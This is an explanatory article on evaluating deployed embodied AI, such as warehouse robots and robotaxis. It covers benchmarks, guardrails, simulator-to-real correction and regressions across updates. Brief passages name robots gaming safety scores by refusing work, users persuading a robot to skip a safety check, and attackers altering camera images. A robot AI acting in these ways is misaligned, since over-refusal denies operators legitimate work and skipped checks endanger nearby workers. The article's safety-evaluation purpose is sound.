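# Continuous evaluation of deployed embodied AI: benchmarks, runtime monitoring and edge-case discovery in one process

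## Embodied AI systems and the evidence gathered about them

An embodied AI system is an AI model together with the body, sensors, controllers and safeguards through which it acts in the physical world. Examples include warehouse robots, robotaxis, drones and humanoids. Many engineers call these systems physical AI, though some use that term more broadly. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, also includes a system that retimes a city's traffic signals and has no single body. Developers test embodied AI systems before release, monitor them in operation and update their software often. Continuous evaluation aims to connect these activities so that a failure in the field changes the next test and the next safeguard.

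Testing the AI model by itself would miss much of what matters, because a robot's success at a task depends on every part between its camera and its fingers. *Physical AI* points out that a model may explain correctly how to pick up a glass and still be unable to estimate the glass's weight, hold it steadily or detect that it has begun to slip.

### One action, from camera to motor

Suppose a warehouse robot is told to move a case of glass jars from a shelf to a packing table. Its *sensors* include cameras that photograph the shelf and encoders that measure the angle of each joint in the arm. Some robot hands also measure touch. *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid maker Figure's account of its own control system, describes fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams.

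The readings go to the *policy*, the learned model that turns observations and instructions into actions. A policy that maps camera images and a language instruction directly to robot actions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The model card for one VLA, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists its inputs as text, images and the robot's readings of its own body, and its output as robot actions in numerical form. The output includes no explanation of the numbers. For the jars, they might be target positions for the arm and fingers over the next fraction of a second. Some developers put a slower reasoning model above the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one that works out the steps of a task, coordinates with the VLA to carry them out and tracks progress until the task is done.

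A *guardrail* is a rule, filter or limit between the policy and the motors that can block, change or stop the policy's actions. *Physical AI* assigns this job to software on the robot. If the policy outputs a command for the hand to keep grasping, the guardrail must be able to block it when a joint is close to its limit, the force is too high or the link to a remote computer has lapsed.

The *low-level controller* converts targets that pass the guardrail into motor commands and corrects small errors as they arise. It runs faster than the policy. In Figure's system, the policy issues joint targets 200 times a second, and a separate controller handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

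*Human operators* assign the work, free stuck robots and answer requests for help. Parada describes a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a reasoning model asks a person for help when it is uncertain. However, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) warns that robots that defer too readily can overwhelm their operators and add delay. If the fleet described below asked for help on one task in ten, its operators would receive 100 requests an hour.

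An action can go wrong at any of these handovers. *Physical AI* separates five states of a command that carelessly written software treats as one: generated, sent, received, acknowledged and physically acted upon. The policy may have produced a good grasp that the guardrail blocked, the network delivered late, or an overheated motor could not carry out.

A useful behaviour may also be too unreliable to serve as a guardrail. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear. Yet the model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about the previous generation, states that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company recommends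 combining several layers: a reasoning model for judgements about context, low-level controllers for collision-free motion and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together stop most hazards. This works only if the layers fail in different situations. If the reasoning model and the guardrail depend on the same camera, and a stack of cases hides a worker from it, both will miss the worker.

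### A fleet of 100 robots

In a hypothetical warehouse, 100 robots of the same design each work 20 hours a day and do 10 tasks an hour. Together they accumulate 2,000 robot-hours and 20,000 tasks a day. Every 14 days the developer installs a new version, meaning one fixed combination of model weights, software, guardrails and settings. Each version therefore does 280,000 tasks in 28,000 robot-hours before the next one replaces it.

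That scale is realistic. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which unload boxes from trailers and containers, handle about 800,000 cases a week worldwide, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The hypothetical fleet does 140,000 tasks a week, but each takes six minutes, presumably longer than lifting one box. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year plan for warehouse humanoids that still depends on successful trials.

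The real fleet closest in size is the one in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), in which 96 robots collected 9,834 episodes of activity in a single run. The paper reports 30 fault incidents on 22 of the robots. Nineteen began with a computing or network fault, such as a machine running out of memory, nine began with a hardware fault, and two began with a robot that was not ready to start. None of these causes is a bad decision by a policy, so testing the model alone would not have revealed any of them.

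### From collisions to plastic on a hot stove

For most of the history of robotics, safety meant *physical safety*, which is avoiding collisions, falls and excessive force. Sinha and colleagues define it as avoiding an unsafe subset of physical states. Let *x(t)* be the state of the robot and its surroundings at time *t* (positions, speeds, forces), and let *U* be the set of states the designers have ruled out. The system is physically safe if *x(t)* is outside *U* at every moment. In the warehouse, *U* might contain every state in which an arm moves faster than walking pace within a metre of a person. Once someone has specified *U*, engineers can use mathematical methods developed over decades to keep the system out of it.

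A robot that follows open-ended instructions also needs *semantic safety*, or contextual safety, which concerns dangers that depend on what objects are and what is happening around them. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of leaving a piece of plastic on a stove, serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. A robot could do any of these with slow, smooth, collision-free movements. Nobody can write down *U* for such dangers, because the list of things one should not do with objects is endless and the relevant facts are hard to infer from the geometry of the scene. A warehouse robot could likewise create a hazard by shelving a case of bleach under a leaking case of ammonia cleaner, even if the placement is geometrically faultless.

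The boundary is not sharp, because a semantic error eventually does physical damage. Sinha and colleagues place both kinds of error on a spectrum, according to how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. The delay makes evidence harder to gather. A collision can show up in the force readings almost at once, but the bleach may sit there for a day before it causes harm, and in the meantime the robot's records list the task as completed.

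Other hazards come from people, such as a user who persuades a robot to skip a safety check or an attacker who edits a warning sign out of the camera images. Hazards also come from the limits of the robot's body. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk. It would not detect the ammonia either, however good its policy was.

### What a body changes for evaluation

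A developer can test a software agent, such as one that edits files or fills in forms, in a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of its working environment. A dry run shows what the agent's commands would do without carrying them out. The developer can also replay recorded inputs to a new version and restore the environment to a saved state after a mistake. These tools work because the agent's surroundings are data, which a computer can copy exactly, although some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For a robot, each of these tools can only estimate what would happen in the world.

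The nearest thing to a sandbox is a simulator or a fenced test area. A simulator has to approximate friction, soft packaging and worn grippers. A fenced area has real friction but little of the warehouse's clutter and traffic. A dry run also requires a prediction of what the action will cause, which increasingly comes from a world model, a learned model of how a scene will change. World models are poor at predicting situations unlike those they were trained on, as Sinha and colleagues observe, so they are weakest in the strange situations where a dry run would be most useful.

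Replay fails more subtly. Suppose the old version gripped the case of jars from the side, and the new version, given the same recorded images, reaches for the top. From then on the recording is no help, because its next image shows the case held from the side and not what the new version's action would have produced. The recording may also be wrong about the original event. *Physical AI* gives the example of a stepper motor, which turns in small fixed increments. Software can count the steps it commanded, but an overloaded motor skips some, so the count doesn't prove where the arm was.

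Rollback fails most clearly, because reinstalling last month's weights takes the developer minutes but does not repair the broken jars. Physical systems generally have no exact and easy reset. *Physical AI* notes that they cannot restart from "a saved state" after a chemical spill.

Simulation and replay are still useful, and their estimates may be very good where engineers can specify the parts and motions in advance. The objection to testing everything in the real world instead is that such safety testing is slow, expensive and, as Sinha and colleagues put it, "unsafe by definition". For example, testing whether a robot drops jars on people puts someone at risk of being hit. They conclude that the case for a robot's safety must rest largely on offline tests, and also that evaluation should be continuous, as it already is in autonomous driving. Offline tests need continuous evaluation because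 their results are estimates, which someone has to keep checking against what happens in operation.

Pausing a software agent usually does little harm, but stopping a robot can be dangerous. A drone that stops its motors falls, and so does a humanoid whose balance controller stops. Even a stationary robot can cause problems. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran out of charge over the holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. The right fallback depends on the situation, and the system often has to choose it faster than a person could. A jar that slips from a gripper one metre up hits the floor in about 0.45 seconds, which is long enough for a policy running at 200 outputs a second to produce 90 outputs but too short for a human supervisor to intervene.

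All 100 warehouse robots run the same weights, so they share any flaw in the policy. Suppose one training run in a hundred yields a policy that grips shrink-wrapped jars too weakly. If each robot had its own separately trained policy, the warehouse could expect about one robot with this flaw and would very rarely see more than four. With a single shared policy, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no robots have the flaw and a 1% chance that all 100 do. The standard deviation rises from about 1 robot to about 10. Averages across many versions would not reveal this difference.

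*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the general problem monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same input, and their agreement can look like reliability. That work concerns language-model software agents, but the mechanism needs only shared weights and similar inputs, so a second warehouse robot with the same policy is a poor checker of the first. Whether the robots fail at the same moment depends on when they encounter the difficult items. The failures are spread over days if shrink-wrapped jars turn up now and then, but occur together if a supplier switches all its packaging on one day.

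More than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan on the night of 31 March 2026, leaving some passengers inside for up to 90 minutes, according to Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, which cites the city's traffic police. The cause was unexplained when the article appeared. The simultaneous failure does not by itself show that the driving model's weights were at fault, because a network or server fault would look much the same from the street.

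Shared weights do have a large advantage for evaluation, because every hour that any robot operates is evidence about the same policy. The warehouse's 100 robots gather 2,000 hours of evidence a day, compared with 20 for a single robot, and when one robot fails, operators know that the other 99 could fail the same way.

### Three sources of evidence

Evidence about such a fleet comes from offline benchmarks, from monitoring and logs during operation, and from edge cases found in the field. An *offline benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases, such as 500 simulated picks, with a scoring rule. The developer runs it before release or away from live operation, and can use it to compare two versions on identical cases. During operation, a *runtime monitor* watches the system and raises an alarm when it estimates that a failure or hazard is likely. The *log* records what the system sensed, proposed,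 did and was prevented from doing. *Edge cases* are rare situations, or rare combinations of ordinary ones, in which the system fails or nearly fails.

Benchmarks, runtime monitoring and edge-case discovery could each feed the others. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm because a case of jars is slipping, and the robot puts it down in time. An engineer checks the log, finds that the case had a new kind of shrink-wrap, and searches the other 99 robots' logs for the same wrap. The search finds eleven more near-drops, eight of which raised no alarm. The engineer adds the wrapped case to the benchmark, sets a guardrail that limits arm speed when the grip is uncertain, and adjusts the monitor to catch the eight it missed. The next version has to pass the new test cases before it reaches the warehouse, where it produces new logs. Researchers have already automated part of this process. *Unsupervised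 Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) presents a method that sorts recorded robot failures into plain-language categories without predefined labels, and reports that the categories improved both the choice of new training data and the monitoring of failures at runtime. However, the method starts from recordings centred on a failure, so it would leave out events that nothing had registered as failures, such as the bleach under the ammonia.

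## What a benchmark score before release shows

Once the engineer has added the shrink-wrapped jars to the benchmark, the next version is tested on them too. Suppose that version completes 410 of 500 simulated picks, or 82%. The score estimates how often the version would succeed on many more cases like these.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, define exactly what such a score estimates. Let *D* be a distribution of cases, meaning the possible situations together with how often each occurs. Let *X* be one case drawn from *D*, and let *M(X, π)* be the score between 0 and 1 that the scoring rule gives policy *π* on that case. The policy's mean performance is

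*μ* = E[*M(X, π)*], with *X* drawn from *D*.

For a deployed robot, *π* must represent the whole version, because the guardrails and controllers also affect whether the jars arrive. A benchmark estimates *μ* by averaging the scores on *n* cases. If the cases are independent draws from *D*, a success rate *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 410 successes in 500, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the version's true success rate on *D* is probably between 79% and 85%.

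That margin reflects only the chance selection of the 500 cases. Changing the version, the mix of cases or the scoring rule can move the score much further. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists the success rates that Google DeepMind published for its newest VLA on a humanoid robot. The robot picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%. An equal mix of the three gives 63.5%. In a warehouse where 80% of picks start on the floor and the rest are split evenly between shelf and table, the same robot would score 51%.

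The choice of test cases therefore affects what a benchmark score measures. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers build these tests, recommends checking whether the cases span the intended abilities "rather than only the easiest cases to generate". It also recommends checking that everyone would interpret the instructions and success conditions the same way, and that test cases have not leaked into training.

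### Judgement, plans and motion

A robot could recognise that bleach is dangerous near ammonia, plan to shelve it elsewhere, and then drop the bottle on the way. Testing only one of these steps would miss failures in the others.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a framework from the group Grid Robotics, distinguishes two ways of testing. In a controlled decision-making test, a model chooses an action based on a fixed description, but the action isn't carried out. In a closed-loop test, the system carries out the action and the model has to respond to the result. The decision-making test is better for diagnosis because a wrong answer can only come from the model, while a closed-loop failure could come from the model, the grasp, the controller or the interface between them. But only the closed-loop test shows whether a sensible decision works when carried out.

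A model that answers well may still behave badly when it controls a robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that refusals learned in text transfer only partially to action. *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a safety benchmark for robots directed by general-purpose AI models, and reports harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92% across six models.

### Recognising danger

ASIMOV-2.0 mainly tests judgement. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wanted realistic dangers without waiting for robots to injure people, so in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* they started from injuries that people already suffer. The US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System collects reports from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals, covering roughly 500,000 injuries a year, each with a short narrative and a diagnostic code. In one narrative, a three-year-old had a pill from a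 grandmother's pill case in their mouth.

The team gave narratives from 2023 to a generator model, which wrote a short scenario for each and an action that an agent might take, such as alerting the grandmother. A critic model checked that the scenario was clear and close to the real report, and that the action was not trivially safe or unsafe. The generator revised both until they passed. Five raters then answered four questions about each scenario: which injury was most likely, how severe it would be, how the action would change the risk, and how severe the injury would be after the action. The team discarded scenarios on which the raters disagreed and kept 319.

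Two other parts of the benchmark use generated videos and images. The first has 287 video clips, each five to ten seconds long. Of these, 94 show a realistic injury and 193 do not, though some of the 193 may look as if they will. The second has 164 images, each paired with a physical limit of the robot, such as lifting at most 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two. The model has to point at the objects the robot can handle safely.

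On the text scenarios, the leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) chose the likeliest injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average, and judged whether the risk was highly severe with 88.7% accuracy. They did worse on questions about actions, scoring 74% on how an action would change the risk and 66% on the severity afterwards. These scores are more relevant to a robot, which has to choose what to do and not just label the scene. The 74% is also less impressive than it looks, because 121 of the 319 actions leave the risk unchanged, so a model that always gave that answer would score 38%.

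The gap was wider on video, where GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower than on text and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average, and within half a second in 56% of clips. Some of this error may come from the human answers. The team kept clips in which the five raters' answers had a standard deviation of up to one second, so their average could have a standard error of about 0.45 seconds. Still, a robot that reacts 0.75 seconds late will not catch a jar dropped from one metre, because the jar lands in under half a second.

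The models did worst at respecting the limits of a robot's body. They violated the stated constraint in 38.6% to 75% of the images, and many of the errors were about what a particular gripper can hold. An image counts as a violation if at least one of the model's points falls inside a box drawn around a forbidden object. A model that pointed at nothing would therefore have no violations, so the violation rate should be read alongside a measure of whether the model still points at the right things.

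Jindal and colleagues checked this when they trained a robotics model on 200 extra pairs of images and constraints. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model they tested, with no significant change in its pointing accuracy. However, the same process generated both the extra images and the test images, so part of the gain may come from their similarity.

These percentages don't measure how often a model would notice danger in a warehouse. The team rebalanced the injury types to include more of the rare ones, and 139 of the 319 text scenarios carry a risk of severe injury. The team also discarded scenarios on which people disagreed, which removed some of the hardest judgements. These choices are reasonable for finding weaknesses, but they make *D* very different from a normal working day.

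### Deciding what the robot may do

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic on 30 July 2026, together with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. The benchmark moves from judging scenes to directing a robot. The model under test is the robot's reasoning model, or orchestrator, and hands subtasks to a VLA through *tool calls*, which are requests to another piece of software. Parada lists tests of whether the orchestrator asks for human help, refuses unsafe tool calls and predicts whether a task is possible. Google's launch post also lists enforcing safety constraints and monitoring the environment. A warehouse version might ask a robot that can lift only 10 kg to fetch a 14 kg case, and give the orchestrator credit for refusing the lift or calling for help.

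The two launch posts give no ASIMOV-Agentic score for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the company's new orchestrator, and refer readers to a safety technical report. They do chart its results on two other safety tests. *Safety instruction following* measures whether a model keeps to physical constraints while it reasons about a task, and *human proximity* measures whether it detects people nearby. Utomo gives the values, which compare ER 2 with its April predecessor and with general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

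| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 2's improvement over ER 1.6 is far too large to be luck on a test of any reasonable size, but its two-point lead over Opus 5 at following instructions could be. If the test had 200 cases and the two models' errors were independent, that difference would have a standard error of 1.7 points. ER 1.6's low scores are also a reason for caution, because it was a specialised robotics model, only four months older than ER 2, and still did much worse on both tests than the general-purpose models.

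The proximity score would have to be broken down by type of error before anyone could use it in a safety case, because its 7% error rate combines people the model missed with empty spaces where it detected someone. Suppose that people come within a metre of the warehouse robots 1,000 times a day. If all the errors are missed people, and the rate carries over, the robots miss 70 approaches a day. If they are all false detections, the robots stop needlessly and nobody is hurt.

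*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic "necessary but insufficient" because it tests a model's behaviour but does not certify the complete system or determine what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. For example, an orchestrator could handle every payload question correctly in the test and then receive the wrong payload limit from the warehouse's configuration file.

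### Scoring what the robot does

Most large tests of executed motion take place in simulators. VLA-Arena, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, places a simulated robot among obstacles and objects it could knock over. Each combination of test suite and difficulty level contains five tasks, and the policy has at most 300 steps to complete each one. The leaderboard reports a success rate and a *safety cost*, which rises by 10 whenever the software detects a listed event. The software checks for fallen objects at the end and for contact with an obstacle at every step, so a gripper that leans on an obstacle for five steps adds 50.

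Code does all of VLA-Arena's scoring, but the result can depend on which release of the software is used. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) scored the same recorded runs of two VLAs, π0 and SmolVLA, with an older and a newer release. The runs, 500 of π0 and 600 of SmolVLA, all came from the lowest level of the moving-obstacles suite. The older release gave π0 an average cost of 6.4 and SmolVLA 3.9, which makes SmolVLA look safer. The newer release gave π0 1.1 and SmolVLA 15.3, which makes π0 look safer.

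The older software checked whether an object had fallen by comparing its final pose with a stored starting pose, which was often wrong. Jiang exposed the fault with a policy that never moves the robot. The old check recorded teapots as fallen in 87% of these trials, and objects in the static-obstacles suite as fallen in all 1,950. It also ran only when the robot had completed its task, so the more often a policy succeeded, the more it was penalized. Removing the fall check from the score almost eliminated π0's apparent disadvantage. Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 have numbers consistent with the faulty software.

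The newer software never raised a false alarm in the motionless test, but its results could also be wrong. It counts an object as fallen only if the object tilts by more than 30 degrees, so it would miss a jar that slid off a shelf and landed upright. Jiang does not treat either ordering of the two policies as a safety ranking.

Running a robot that does nothing is an easy way to check any benchmark of this kind. In the warehouse's 500 simulated picks, it should complete no tasks and knock nothing over, so if the benchmark records either, the scoring is wrong. Using a language model as the judge instead would introduce other errors. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which such a judge missed nearly 83% of unsafe robot trajectories, either calling them safe or picking out the wrong step.

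Repeating a simulated test may give a different result even when the scoring rule is correct. At the next level of difficulty, Jiang ran the policies live under both releases with matching random seeds. Only 366 of 500 π0 runs and 121 of 600 SmolVLA runs produced the same actions each time. A developer who sees one simulated pick change from success to failure after an update should rerun it several times before attributing the change to the update.

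### How well simulated success predicts real success

Google DeepMind tested its orchestrators with both real and simulated robots. In the figures that Utomo copied, ER 2 succeeded 60.0% of the time when it directed a VLA on a real robot and 42.9% of the time with a simulated one. ER 1.6 scored 48.6% and 37.4%. If the tasks were comparable, the simulator ranked the two models correctly but understated both success rates and showed only about half of the improvement (5.5 points in simulation, 11.4 on real robots).

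Researchers usually describe the match between simulation and reality with the Pearson correlation, *ρ*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A constant error does not affect it, so a simulator that overstated every success rate by 20 percentage points would still have a correlation of 1. A simulator with a high correlation therefore helps a developer choose between versions, but does not give their real success rates.

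How well simulated results correlate with real ones also depends on what is being compared. Badithela and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which simulated rankings of policies, or of conditions for one policy, matched real rankings well. Predicting what one policy will do with one object is much harder, and they tested how well simulation does this. They rebuilt a real robot arm and its table in a physics simulator and made 3D models of about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They then ran the same cases in the simulator and on the real robot, giving partial credit for a grasp that did not lead to a completed task.

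The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and was tested on the same task with other objects. The correlation between its simulated and real scores was 0.72. The second policy was π0, which the team had trained further on seven objects. Its correlation was 0.59 when an object could start in any of four positions. When the team excluded the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05.

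The policy, the simulator and the objects had not changed. With the hard position included, the simulator's results at least distinguished hard starts from easy ones. Among the three easy positions, they did not help predict which attempts would fail. This is a problem for a developer whose policy is nearly ready for release. Such a policy presumably handles the obvious difficulties, and its remaining failures may depend on small details of friction or lighting that the simulator reproduces inaccurately.

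Repeating a real-world trial from the same starting position can also give a different outcome, because no one can put an object back in exactly the same place. To reduce the effect of these small differences, Badithela and colleagues ran 20 simulated attempts for each real starting position, varying the position within a two-centimetre square, and averaged the results.

A learned world model can replace the physics engine. It generates video of what the robot's cameras would see after each action, and can set up a new scene from a picture or a text description, so engineers don't have to build the scene by hand. Some of the studies that Badithela and colleagues cite as evidence of good rankings use video models. However, they warn that these models hallucinate and still struggle to reproduce real dynamics, and they leave for future work the question of how well a world model predicts paired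 real trials, case by case. The evidence therefore better supports using a world model to choose between two versions than to estimate a real success rate.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A biased simulator can still reduce the number of real trials needed if someone measures the bias. SureSim, Badithela and colleagues' method, measures it by running a small number of cases both in simulation and on the real robot. The method applies *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few accurate measurements. Others have used the technique to count spiral galaxies from a large set of computer classifications and a small set of human ones.

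Let *f* be a simulated score and *Y* a real one. With *N* simulated trials and a separate set of *n* paired trials, the estimate of real performance is

*μ̂* = (mean of *f* over the *N* simulated trials) + (mean of *Y* − *f* over the *n* pairs).

The second term is called the *rectifier*. It is negative if the simulator is too optimistic and positive if it is too pessimistic.

Suppose the new warehouse version succeeds in 82% of 1,000 simulated trials. Engineers also run 50 paired cases, each tested both in the simulator and on the real robot, with 40 successes in the simulator and 35 on the robot. The robot's success rate is 10 points lower (70% versus 80%), so the corrected estimate is 82% − 10 points = 72%.

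The uncertainty depends on how often the two disagree. Say they disagree in seven pairs, with the simulator alone succeeding in six and the real robot alone in one. The difference is then −1 six times, +1 once and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of 7/50 − 0.1² = 0.13. The variance of the whole estimate is

0.82 × 0.18/1,000 + 0.13/50 ≈ 0.00015 + 0.0026 = 0.00275,

and its square root is a standard error of about 5.2 points. The 50 real trials by themselves would give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of 6.5 points. To reach 5.2 points with real trials alone, the engineers would need about 76 of them.

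Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs. Running a million simulated trials instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error only from 5.2 points to 5.1. The engineers would do better to run more pairs or make the simulator match reality more often.

This estimator gains nothing from a simulator that is poor enough. If the totals stay at 40 and 35 successes but the simulated and real results disagree in 11 pairs (eight one way and three the other), the variance of the difference rises to 0.21. That equals the variance of the real results, so the simulated trials no longer help. In general, simulation helps only if *ρ* is greater than half the ratio of the simulated scores' standard deviation to the real scores'. The threshold in this example is 0.44, and seven disagreements correspond to a correlation of 0.65.

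The experiments fit this pattern. Badithela and colleagues used confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials and do not assume a bell curve. For the tomato policy, with 60 pairs and 700 additional simulations, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to reach the same precision without simulation. For π0, the reduction was over 20% at a correlation of 0.59 and zero at −0.05. These reductions are useful when a person has to reset the table for each trial, but the method is far from replacing real tests.

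The guarantee holds only if the paired cases and the additional simulated cases are independent draws from the conditions of interest. Ideally, engineers would draw a large set of real situations, simulate all of them and choose at random which ones to try on the robot. The experiments could only approximate this because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The team assumed that its 120 objects represented the real distribution and drew the extra simulated objects from an existing digital library, leaving out kinds with no real counterpart.

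Suppose that 80% of the warehouse's tasks involve rigid boxes, on which the simulator overestimates success by 5 points, and 20% involve shrink-wrapped cases, on which it overestimates success by 30 points. The average bias is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points, and the correct estimate is 72%. If the engineers choose only boxes for the paired trials, perhaps because boxes are easier to reset, they will subtract 5 points and report 77%. They cannot detect this mistake from the standard error, which may even shrink because the simulator and the robot agree more often on boxes.

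The same problem arises if the warehouse starts to receive different goods after the test. Engineers also cannot safely reuse the old correction for a new version of the policy, because the simulator's errors depend partly on how the policy moves. A policy that grips from the top may never encounter the badly simulated friction that made the previous one fail.

### What the average leaves out

Even a well-corrected score of 72% is an average. At that rate, about 78,000 of the 280,000 tasks that a version attempts would fail, and the score doesn't show how. Leaving a case on the shelf and dropping it on a worker both score zero. Finding the rare, dangerous failures requires a test that searches for them instead of sampling typical cases.

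A separate safety score helps, but a robot can score well on it by refusing to work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends reporting refusals, safe completions, serious violations and excessive refusals separately. For the warehouse, separate figures would distinguish a version that safely moves 90% of the cases from one that refuses to move 90% of them.

Many judgement tests also don't measure response time. A call to a large model can take seconds, so the highest-scoring model may be too slow to prevent an accident. Smaller, faster models generally did worse on ASIMOV-2.0, where GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the most likely injury. A developer who reports the large model's score but installs the small one on the robot has tested the wrong model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes measuring the whole delay from observation to action, including the network,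 the tools and the controller, against a stated deadline.

According to the same framework, existing benchmarks cover risk recognition and precautions before an action fairly directly, but researchers still lack executable tests for delayed consequences, sudden disturbances, recovery, cancelling an action and handing control to a person. Most simulated tasks end when the object reaches its destination, so a robot that shelved the bleach under the ammonia would pass.

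## Why one evaluation does not cover later versions

The warehouse developer's corrected score of 72% describes a version that the developer will replace in 14 days. The next version needs its own evaluation because a test result is evidence about one version in particular operating conditions, and an update can change how the robots behave in cases that nobody meant to change. Evidence about rare failures takes longer to gather than the time between updates, so the developer replaces every version before anyone has finished evaluating it.

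The conclusion is weaker if some of the old evidence carries over, and most of the disagreement is about how much of it does.

### "The change was small"

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes testing for lost competence, worse timing and new hazards after any change to the model, prompt, map, skill library or safety monitor.

Many updates are small, and a developer who moves one shelf on the map can reasonably keep nearly all the old evidence. With conventional software, engineers can decide systematically what to retest by tracing which parts of a program depend on an edited line and rerunning only the tests that involve those parts. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) explain that this fails for a retrained model because training changes the weights and not the source code, so there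 is no edited line to trace.

They also measured how much one retrained module can affect a task. In their simulation, two robot arms put a peg into a hole using four separately trained modules, which reach, grasp, lift and place. Swapping only the reaching module for another trained version changed the success rate of the whole task by anywhere from +55 to −59 percentage points. Measuring how differently the modules behaved failed to identify the most influential one. Testing each module alone on its own step was a much better guide. These were small networks from separate training runs, so the swings are probably larger than a routine VLA update would cause. Still, an update counts as small only if its effect is small, which the developer learns by testing.

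Larger models can also change more than the training method suggests. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes experiments with a UR5 robot arm in which a team fine-tuned the VLA OpenVLA with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Action accuracy reached 1.0 in training, but on examples the team had already checked, the new model's outputs differed markedly from the old model's.

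### Skills lost in retraining

Several teams have measured how retraining affects abilities it was not meant to change. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a VLA that had learned 117 simulated tasks, fine-tuned it on a new one with about 45 demonstrations, and tested it on 20 of the old tasks. As training continued, the model improved on the new task but got steadily worse at the old ones. With too much training, it began to get worse at the new task too.

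Their remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

*θ* = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>before</sub> + *αθ*<sub>after</sub>,

where *α* is between 0 and 1. The averaged model keeps more of its old abilities and copes better with variations of the new task. It is also a third policy, different from both of the models that went into it, so it needs its own evaluation.

Letting a robot learn by practising has similar risks. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) trained a small VLA by trial and error on seven simulated tasks. They counted a task as collapsed if its success rate fell below half of its starting value. In three runs with a standard training setup, four, one and zero tasks collapsed. With a second setup, which learned how much to experiment, four, six and five collapsed. With their own method,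 no tasks collapsed in the main comparison, but average performance did not improve.

They warn that the ability to do a single task can disappear while the average looks healthy. Their worst runs illustrate this poorly, because the average fell from 65% to as low as 17%, which any benchmark would catch. The run that lost one task is more worrying because its average was 47%, which a developer could easily mistake for a moderate decline on every task.

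*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the situation closest to the warehouse's. Its system retrains a VLA on recordings of its own work and tests each candidate on live tasks before adopting it. Over ten simulated tasks, the system rejected 5 of 12 candidates and succeeded 73.8% of the time. A system that retrained on a schedule and deployed every result succeeded 65.8% of the time, barely better than the 64.8% of one that never retrained.

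On a real robot, the team deployed one update that the system had rejected. The robot then succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 without the update. This 20-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points, so chance could explain it. The simulated results are stronger evidence. The checks rejected the first candidate update on four tasks, and on three of them, deploying every update did worse than never updating.

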